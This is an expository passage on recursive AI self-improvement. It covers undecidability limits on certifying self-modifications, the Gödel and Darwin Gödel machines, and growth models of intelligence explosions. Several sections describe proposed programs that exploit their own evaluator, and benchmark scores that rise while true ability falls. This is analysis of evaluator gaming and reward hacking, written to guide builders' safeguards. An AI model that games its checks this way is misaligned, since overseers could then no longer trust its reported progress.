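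This complicates the view, shared by Genewein and colleagues, that progress came largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. It also makes the historical rates difficult to apply to a system that improves its own software on a fixed set of chips. Part of the measured gain appeared only because companies were training much larger models, so the same discoveries would have saved less if computing power had not grown. Growth models that attribute the whole 3-fold annual gain to research may therefore overestimate what such a system could achieve. The system may also choose the wrong ideas to pursue if it relies on small experiments, because an idea that saves little in a small model may save much more in a large one.

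## Deciding whether a self-modification is an improvement

A system that rewrites its own software needs a way to decide which changes to keep. This is easy if the change only has to make a chip run a known calculation faster, because the system can time the calculation. It is much harder to tell whether a new planning or learning method will help on tasks the system has not yet encountered. Accepting bad changes also damages the system's ability to make later ones, while rejecting good changes stops it from improving.

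### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

One such property is "outputs 1 when given the input 0". Suppose a checker could always detect it. For any program M, we could write a second program that runs M, ignores the result, and then outputs 1. The second program has the property exactly when M halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

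Giving the same outputs as the current version is also a property of this kind, so no checker can always confirm that a rewrite meant only to save time leaves the results unchanged.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sees the theorem as an obstacle for a system that searches arbitrary programs for a more intelligent successor. He accepts that it need not affect programs designed for a specific goal. For example, a programmer can often prove that a particular sorting routine works, although no method can do this for every program.

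### A program that defeats its checker

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to systems that update themselves. They call the automatic check a certifier. It receives the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and must always stop and either accept or reject q. Each program has a true score, which may be impossible to compute. A certifier is sound if it accepts only replacements with a higher true score, and complete if it accepts every such replacement.

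Either guarantee is trivial to achieve alone, since rejecting everything is sound and accepting everything is complete. Moser and colleagues prove that no certifier has both. In their simplest example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. The current program p outputs 0. The proposed program q runs the certifier on p and q, then does the opposite of what the decision calls for:

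- If the certifier accepts q, q outputs 0, so it is no improvement and the certifier is not sound.
- If the certifier rejects q, q outputs 1, so it is an improvement and the certifier is not complete.

A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows that a program can refer to its own text in this way. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that not all programs get the same score.

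Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit program that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. They regard this program as the formal counterpart of a system learning to exploit its evaluator.

A weaker requirement is that a search procedure find one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains any. Even a procedure that can read the code generating the list fails on the following list. The first entry is a program that runs the search, then outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise. The other entries are all copies of p. If the search picks the first entry, that entry is worthless, and if it picks any other, it misses the only improvement.

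Randomness does not help either. Suppose a certifier flips coins, always stops, and errs with probability at most one-third. An ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when it is at least one-half. That program would be sound and complete, which is impossible. Keeping the certifier's code secret makes a counterexample harder to construct, but one still exists. A proposer can also learn to predict a secret certifier from its past decisions. The theorems do not cover certifiers that consult a person.

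### What time limits restore

The guarantees hold again if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed time. The system can then generate a limited number of proposals, run each until it finishes or reaches the limit, and return the first that beats the current version. With 100 proposals, and a minute each to generate and to test, this takes at most about three hours and 20 minutes. The self-defeating program no longer breaks the guarantees, because it always runs out of time and scores 0. To finish, it would have to run the whole search, which includes running that same program up to the time limit.

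Moser and colleagues wrote a Lean proof of their results on certifiers, search and time limits. They also show that when a benchmark has a time limit, a program's benchmark score can rise while its true score falls. The benchmark score counts only the tasks the program gets right before the time limit, while the true score counts every task it eventually gets right. The table gives their construction for ten tasks.

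| Update | Right and fast | Right but too slow | Wrong | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one task faster and breaks another that was too slow to count toward the benchmark score. The certifier is right about the score every time, but after five updates the system has lost half its ability. This failure can happen without self-reference or any attempt to fool the test, so it is a more realistic worry than the self-defeating program. A longer time limit would reveal the loss.

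### Proving each change: the Gödel machine

The best-known design that never accepts an unproven change is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed as a theoretical problem solver. Its initial software has two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The software also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, what is known about the environment, and the utility the machine should maximise. The machine improves itself as follows:

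1. The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites together with proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that switching to a rewrite now gives higher expected utility than continuing to run the current software.
3. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

A system that keeps its current software also keeps looking for better rewrites. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that waiting for another rewrite is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial search method. But if the axioms describe the environment falsely, the system may prove that a harmful change is better.

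If the machine will run for years, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the brief time it takes to install. But many real improvements can't be proved to be improvements. Under Moser and colleagues' simple score, showing that q improves on p requires showing that p never outputs 1, which may be unprovable even if p runs forever. They conclude that any sound machine of this kind misses infinitely many improvements.

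Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher uses a form of universal search, which has an enormous constant factor. Yampolskiy also mentions Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. A machine therefore can't easily justify handing control to a successor by arguing that the successor's proofs will be reliable.

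Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. People usually don't know in advance whether a useful change can be proved useful, and the machine can search for a proof. This is a fair answer to Rice's theorem, but writing the axioms remains a problem. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code using a language model. Whether the tool helps or hinders the model depends on how the model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer.

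### Testing each change: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues' own system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
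2. Use the parent's test logs to propose a new feature, and have the parent add it to a copy of its own code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add the agent to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The scores are dated because they come from older models, but the comparisons are still informative.

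In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. In another, the system always modified its latest version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The archive avoided this problem. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage.

Testing on few tasks can also reward luck. If 80 versions each had a 20% chance of solving each task, the best of them would solve about a third of a 60-task test by chance. The Polyglot run shows a similar gap, with the best agent scoring 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both.

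Most of the gain was real, however, because it carried over to other tests. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the changes raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent developed on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the code around the language model, and one SWE-bench run took about two weeks. It also relied on the assumption that an agent that is better at the test tasks is better at improving itself. This is plausible for programming, because changing the agent is a programming task, but a system tested on its poetry might write better poems without getting better at changing its own code.

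### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption by letting the system rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. Their system matched the earlier one on programming, and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Procedures it had developed on those tasks, such as keeping a memory and tracking performance, then helped it produce better agents for grading mathematics. So it became better at making improvements, but the language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

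Other successors change how the system judges its agents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley–Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of all an agent's descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate that value.

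Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which goes further by letting its evaluators evolve along with its agents. This could prevent agents from overfitting a fixed test, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a rising score reflects better agents. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find that current systems still rely on outside tests, and that language models revising their own answers without such feedback often stop improving after a few rounds or get worse.

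### Problems without a fastest program

Even a system that judged every self-modification correctly might never reach a best version of itself, because some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967. For example, there is a problem for which any program that takes T steps can be replaced by one that takes at most log T steps on all but finitely many inputs, and the new program can be replaced in the same way, without end.

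Blum's theorem does not give a method for endless self-improvement. Blum also proved in 1971 that, for any problem, no algorithm can turn every program that solves it into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. The problems in his theorem are artificial and extremely hard. If a problem's running time can repeatedly be reduced to its logarithm, then for large enough n every program that solves it must take more than 2ⁿ steps, more than 2^(2ⁿ) steps, and more than any fixed tower of such exponentials. Nobody could run such a program on large inputs, so the theorem does not show that practical problems lack a fastest program.

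### Mahoney's bound on self-rewriting

Another proposed limit concerns how much a program can learn from rewriting itself. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents receive no outside information about how to improve. According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney later proved that in an endless series of programs that each write a better successor, the Kolmogorov complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

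The bound holds because a short program can reproduce the nth version from the first version and the number n, by running the first to produce the second, and so on. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so a million rewrites add only about 20 bits. Peter de Blanc, whom McCabe (2008) quotes in a mailing-list reply, gives the example of a machine that copies itself and adds one to a stored model number. This produces infinitely many different machines, so their complexity cannot stay below any fixed limit, but none of them is more capable than the first.

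The proof is sound, but complexity in this sense does not measure capability. *Complexity and Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that adding random bits to a program increases its complexity without making it better at mathematics, while a short program could simulate an entire civilisation. AlphaZero's trained network, for example, has millions of numbers, but if the random choices in training come from a short seed, the rules of the game and the training code are enough to reproduce them. Training therefore added almost nothing to AlphaZero's Kolmogorov complexity, yet it turned random play into play that beat the leading chess program.

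Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A slow program may contain enough information to work out a good chess move, but a faster successor can find the move before the game ends. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* uses this difference in speed to explain why a machine would build a successor that it could in principle simulate.

Mahoney's bound also applies only to closed systems. In an exchange quoted by Denis (2008), Mahoney excluded machine learning and evolution from his definition because they use information that was not available at the start. A real AI system can run experiments, read new papers and collect data from users, so the bound does not limit what it learns.

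### Certifying one's own generality

A system might also try to establish that it has become generally intelligent. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that this claim has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure success, and the resources allowed. It also argues that no algorithm, including the system itself, can correctly decide for every agent whether that agent meets such a definition, because Rice's theorem covers this kind of property. Majumdar concludes that self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on a system certifying its own generality.

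His point about specifying the tasks is useful. Suppose an agent must succeed on 95% of tasks and fails on 4.9%. If the tasks it fails become slightly more common, it no longer qualifies, even though the agent hasn't changed.

The impossibility result matters less for self-improvement. A program can compute a system's score on a finite list of tasks, each with a time limit, by running them all. If there are too many to run, it can test a random sample and report the margin of error. A system can also find that one version of itself does better than another on the relevant tasks without certifying that it is general.

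### What a builder can do

Moser and colleagues recommend making the limits of each check explicit. A builder can set a fixed time limit for each task and a fixed number of proposals per round, then occasionally retest accepted versions with a much longer time limit. In the ten-task example, a longer limit would reveal the first loss immediately. It is not yet known how fast such losses can build up if the system adapts to the retest schedule.

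The builder should also keep some tests out of the improvement loop. Every time the system uses a test result to choose a version, that test becomes a less reliable measure of progress, so the reserved tests should guide as few decisions as possible. They also need enough tasks to detect an improvement, and smaller improvements require more. If each version attempts its own random sample of tasks, reliably distinguishing a success rate of 60% from 50% takes roughly 200 tasks per version, while distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 5,000. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces the number needed.

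A single score can hide losses as well. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. The builder has to decide which abilities matter and how much of one to give up for another, and can then reject any change that lowers an essential score too far. Yampolskiy also warns that small bugs may accumulate over many versions until the system fails, so it helps to compare new versions with much older ones as well as with their immediate predecessors.

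The builder can also compare the score the system optimises with evidence it does not optimise, such as expert reviews of a random sample of its work. If the score keeps rising while the reviews get worse, the builder should stop accepting changes, return to an archived version from before the two diverged, and correct the test before continuing. If a change is simple enough, such as a faster sorting routine, a proof that the new code gives the same results as the old one can replace some of this testing.

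## Calculating how far self-improvement goes when each step is harder

Even if a system accepts only genuine improvements, each one may take more work to find than the last. Whether self-improvement slows down before it leads far beyond human ability depends on how fast the work per improvement rises compared with the system's ability to do that work, though several writers have concluded that it must slow down.

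### The case that hardness limits self-improvement

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam put numbers on the argument in two blog posts that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes. In computational chemistry, his example, a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, but accurate modelling is still hard because the work grows much faster than the system being modelled. Naam suggests that designing minds may be similar. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N², he argues, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the AI's is 2, the AI can do twice the team's work, which is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 70% of 2.

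This calculation is inconsistent. If the work needed to build an AI at level N grows as N², a team at level 1 did four units of work to build an AI at level 2. That AI works twice as fast, so in the same time it can do eight units, which is enough to build a successor at level √8, or about 2.83. The successor is 1.41 times as intelligent as the AI that built it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that an AI would not need to accept a successor at 70% of its level, because it could copy itself.

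A related argument from online forums is that a machine redesigning its own hardware and software would soon get stuck, because laying out a computer chip and managing a program's memory both involve NP-hard problems. But compilers avoid the hard versions of register allocation, and a chip designer needs a good layout, not a provably optimal one. If existing layouts are within 5% of the best possible, progress is limited by how little room for improvement remains, and even a proof that P = NP could not improve them by more than 5%.

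Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, takes the singularity to mean exponential growth in intelligence on some reasonable scale. He doubts it will happen, partly because easy improvements run out and because no gain in performance makes undecidable problems decidable. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a system can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

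Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that if resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. One reason to expect rising resistance is that a system may make the easy discoveries first, though Benthall does not consider this argument decisive.

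### Which replies succeed

*Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the general argument from five premises:

1. Most tasks an intelligent agent has to solve are in hard complexity classes.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only for small inputs.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than other agents.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
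5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

The claim that an agent's tasks are hard usually relies on results about finding exact answers to the worst instances, but agents seldom need such answers. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote that people who work on computationally hard problems need never fear a lack of work. But he gave chess and Go as examples of what AI had already mastered, and both are hard in the same sense.

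Computational complexity limits all solvers, but that does not mean the best agent can be only slightly ahead of the others. Aaronson, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, writes that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems in polynomial time. Their imperfect rules of thumb would only have to be better than the ones we inherited from evolution. This is a good reply to the claim that P ≠ NP keeps machines near the human level, but it does not show that a machine could keep improving, because each better rule of thumb may be harder to find than the last.

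*Complexity no Bar to AI* also mentions faster code, specialised chips and more computers. These help a great deal if the work grows as N², but very little if it doubles with each level.

Small advantages can have large effects, especially in competition. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. That difference gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game and about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match, if we ignore draws. Brains show a similar pattern. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't 11 times better at catching mice, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron may add less than the one before, but humans dominate the planet. These examples refute the premise that small gains in performance always bring small rewards, but they don't show how fast a system can improve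 itself.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects the last premise because advantages can compound, as interest does. But whether self-improvement compounds is the question in dispute. If each gain speeds up research by less than the next gain's difficulty slows it down, the rate of growth falls.

Many AI systems together can also make up for the limited ability of each one. A digital copy of a human brain would be no better at NP-hard problems than the original, but running millions of copies could still transform society. *Complexity no Bar to AI* concludes that deriving limits on AI from computing resources requires working out how resources affect abilities and how abilities affect outcomes.

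### A growth model

A simple model takes the first part of that task, from research to ability. Let I be the speed at which a system does research, so that a system at level 2 does twice as much per year as one at level 1. Suppose the work needed to raise I by a small fixed amount is proportional to I^m. Dividing the research speed by this difficulty gives the rate of improvement:

dI/dt = I / I^m = I^(1 − m)

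The table assumes that the system starts at level 1 and initially improves at a rate of one level per year.

| Difficulty of the next small step | Growth | Years to level 2 | Years to level 10 | Years to level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (m = −1) | Explosive, infinite after one year | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Constant (m = 0) | Exponential | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Rises as I (m = 1) | Linear | 1 | 9 | 99 |
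| Rises as I² (m = 2) | Like the square root of time | 1.5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Doubles with each level | Nearly logarithmic | 1 | 90 | 9 × 10²⁷ |

Growth is explosive for any m below 0. Naam assumes that reaching level N takes N² units of work in total. The next small step then takes work proportional to N, so m = 1, which corresponds to the linear row.

None of these cases has a finite ceiling, but growth can become negligible. When difficulty doubles with each level, the step from level 99 to level 100 alone takes about half of the 9 × 10²⁷ years.

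Walsh suggests that a system might improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below some fixed level. For example, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2. Yampolskiy replies that gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also shrink, but their sum grows without limit. He is right, although the sum takes 12,367 steps to pass 10 and about 1.5 × 10⁴³ to pass 100.

These descriptions depend on the choice of scale. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) note in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that growth can look exponential by one measure of intelligence and linear by another, such as its logarithm. For example, a system whose speed doubles every year can handle only one more item each year on a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps for n items. So m depends on how hard it is to make research faster, not on how hard that problem is.

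Research speed also leaves out part of what people mean by intelligence. Walsh argues that a dog would not become good at chess merely by thinking faster. Everitt and colleagues cite the reply that an AI could also find better ways to represent problems, so it need not rely on speed.

### Why Naam's spreadsheet converges

In his second post, Naam presented a spreadsheet by a reader, Paul Baumbart, in which almost every form of nonlinear difficulty made intelligence plateau. The spreadsheet assumed that a system at level 1 could create one at level 2. If difficulty grows with the square of the level, level 2 takes four times as much work as level 1.

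Under one rule that fits this description, every generation has the same time and computing power and designs its successor from scratch. A system at level I does 4I units of work in that time and can build a successor whose level is the square root of that number, or 2√I. Starting from 1, the levels are 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4, where a system can build only another system at the same level.

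This ceiling comes from the rule, not from the squared difficulty. A system at level 4 could work four times as long and build a successor at level 8, which takes 64 units. Alternatively, it could improve its existing design, which already contains 16 units of work. Another 16 units would take it to level √32, or about 5.66, and later generations would each gain nearly two levels. *Complexity no Bar to AI* criticises the fixed amount of computation in Naam's model for a similar reason. Even if each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, a system that can acquire more computers need not level off.

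### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists often describe rising difficulty with r, the number of times the level of software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the model, reaching level I takes total effort proportional to I^(m + 1), if m is greater than −1. It follows that

r = 1 / (1 + m).

Let r be the number of doublings in the level of software for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI does all the research and hardware stays fixed, growth is exponential when r = 1 and faster than exponential when r is greater. Naam's N² assumption gives r = 1/2, so doubling the level of software takes four times the cumulative effort.

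Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho examined the evidence in 2024 and, according to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), found that r could be above 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields. In a 2025 forecast, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This corresponds to m from 1.5 to about −0.7, which includes both slower-than-linear and explosive growth.

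Estimates of r are rough because researchers have to infer effort from figures such as staff numbers. Crediting all progress to research effort also overstates r, since computing power grew along with the workforce and some algorithmic gains appeared only because models became larger. The value of r may also fall as the best ideas run out.

Whether r is above or below 1 matters less for moderate gains than for the long run. In the model, reaching level 100 takes 3.8 years if r = 1.1 and 6.0 years if r = 0.9. The level becomes infinite only in the first case, after 11 years. An error in r that changes the predicted type of growth may therefore have only a modest effect on how long the first hundredfold improvement takes.

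### The time each generation takes

The model treats improvement as continuous, although a real system may have to wait months for its successor. In August 2026 Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showed that this changes which kinds of growth are possible. He calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, there can be only finitely many generations before any date. Each adds a finite amount, so the level cannot become infinite in finite time, however fast it grows. (Ord uses r for the exponent 1 − m, which is not the r defined above.)

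In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, each generation of computers takes less time to develop than the last. Suppose AI takes over the research behind faster computers, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years.

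A minimum generation time stops the doublings from speeding up indefinitely. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long, the first four take 22.5 months. If no generation can take less than one month, the level then doubles once a month. Growth is then only exponential, but it still multiplies the level by 4,096 in a year.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines may take decades, and improving a model's initial training takes months. Rewriting the software around a fixed model can take seconds, but he expects useful changes of this kind to run out quickly. He considers it plausible that growth will accelerate while automation shortens each generation, continue exponentially once generations can't get any shorter, and then level off.

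Growth could level off because of physical limits on hardware, the limits of neural networks, or a lack of suitable training data. It could also stop well before reaching any of these limits if the first system has flaws it cannot overcome. Self-improvement could be safe or unsafe without a ceiling. Ord points out that making research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

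He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, even in a continuous model. If the rate of improvement is I × log I, the level grows as an exponential of an exponential. This might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew.

### Experiments and computing power

Research needs experiments as well as ideas. If the number of AI researchers grows but they have the same computers for experiments, the effect on research depends on how well additional thinking can replace additional computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. The two inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

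The table assumes that computing power and labour count equally and that researchers working in parallel do not slow one another down. The last column applies Whitfill and Wu's conditions to this case.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the labour and the same computers | Growth is explosive if |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times as much | r > 1 |
| 1 | 10 times as much | r > 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | m < −1 |

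With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the research effort. The system's growing speed eventually stops helping, so the rate of improvement becomes proportional to 1/I^m instead of I/I^m. Each case therefore moves down the growth table, with linear growth if difficulty is constant and square-root growth if difficulty rises in proportion to I. Growth is explosive only if ideas become easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could cause explosive growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

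Two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies shifted towards it strongly enough to suggest an elasticity of 2.58. The second estimate assumes that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

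The data are not good enough to show which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of possible large experiments never changes, which could badly distort the second estimate. The staff numbers also include people who did no research.

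Better experimental design might ease the bottleneck. If researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from experiments a thousandth of its size, the same computers can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu note that such a fixed gain does not change the conditions for explosive growth. A system that kept learning to use ever smaller experiments could change them, though some ideas show their full benefit only in large models.

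Computing power may also grow during self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI systems can do that research, a company could run 18 times as many within hours by reassigning computers, or within weeks by installing new ones. Rising difficulty would then be much less of an obstacle to the thinking, but the systems would still have to run experiments.

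### Data and tests in the world

Benthall argues that prediction, which is essential to most intelligent behaviour, limits how far a system can improve by rewriting itself. In his model, a system predicts by updating prior beliefs with data. It can improve the accuracy of this calculation only until the result is exact, and the speed only up to the hardware's limit. Benthall says the system cannot intelligently improve its prior beliefs without new data, so further progress depends on better hardware or data.

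Benthall's model does not include an estimate of how far away the limits on accuracy and speed are, and they may be far. His point about prior beliefs is narrower than it sounds, because a system can use data from earlier tasks to choose better starting assumptions for new ones, even if a strict Bayesian would call this an update. His stronger conclusion is that a system's progress may depend on how quickly it can get informative data.

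Genewein and colleagues doubt that human writing can grow fast enough to train ever larger models. Training models repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. But a system can use extra computation to improve its answers and then train on the results, much as AlphaZero trained on the results of its searches. Simulators can also supply data where they are accurate enough. Elsewhere, a system has to collect evidence at the pace of the processes it studies, such as chemical reactions.

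Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates agents that must test hypotheses to make progress. An agent of intelligence β, between 0 and 1, picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise chooses at random. If a fraction q of hypotheses are useful, it chooses a useful one with probability β + (1 − β)q. With q = 10%, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 4.8 times as often as one with β = 0.1. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches but never exceeds 0.9/0.1 = 9.

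In this simulation, intelligence does not shorten the tests. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 9.4 time units when tests were quick, as in software, and 902 when each test took 100 times as long. Luuk's result illustrates why slow tests could limit even a very intelligent system, but it depends on its assumptions. A real system might run many tests at once, or design one test to answer several questions. The ninefold limit also depends on setting the weaker agent's β to 0.1. If that agent's β were 0.0009, the limit would be a thousandfold when compared with an agent at 0.9.

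### What approximation leaves of the hardness results

Genewein and colleagues accept that complexity theory limits even a superintelligent system. For example, it could not prove that every chess move it makes is perfect, because that would require searching far too many positions. But it could play extremely well with much less computation, so they call such negative results "somewhat vacuous in practice". A theorem would establish a limit on a system's useful abilities only if it showed that even good approximate solutions are hard to find.

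Some theorems, such as Håstad's result for MAX-3SAT, do show how good an efficient approximation can be, but nobody has proved one for the task of improving AI research. Genewein and colleagues think it may often be impossible to know how good an approximation can be, or how much computation it needs, without finding it and running it. They therefore recommend predicting AI abilities mainly from experiments, with theory as a supplement. They suggest looking for scaling laws that could predict from early results when self-improvement will level off.

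### Measuring the acceleration

Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its own AI progress, which is compatible with heavy use of AI in research. If AI made coding ten times faster and coding took 40% of research time, research as a whole would be only 1.56 times faster, by Amdahl's law. We also can't use this finding to tell which row of the growth table is correct, because the model assumes that AI does all the research.

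A growth rate that kept rising as AI took over more of the work would be evidence of a strengthening feedback loop. A sustained doubling of research speed would not be enough, because progress would only follow the old curve twice as fast. Ord warns that even a rising growth rate does not imply that growth will reach infinity in finite time. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, the level after t months would be about e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

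Ord argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out explosive growth unless we already know the form of the growth equation. The choice of measure also matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. Ord points out that this estimate could become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on one kind of computer task, even if it still learned slowly or lacked creativity. He recommends that AI companies also report their generation times, especially for initial training and later reinforcement learning, because these limit how quickly one improvement can contribute to the next.
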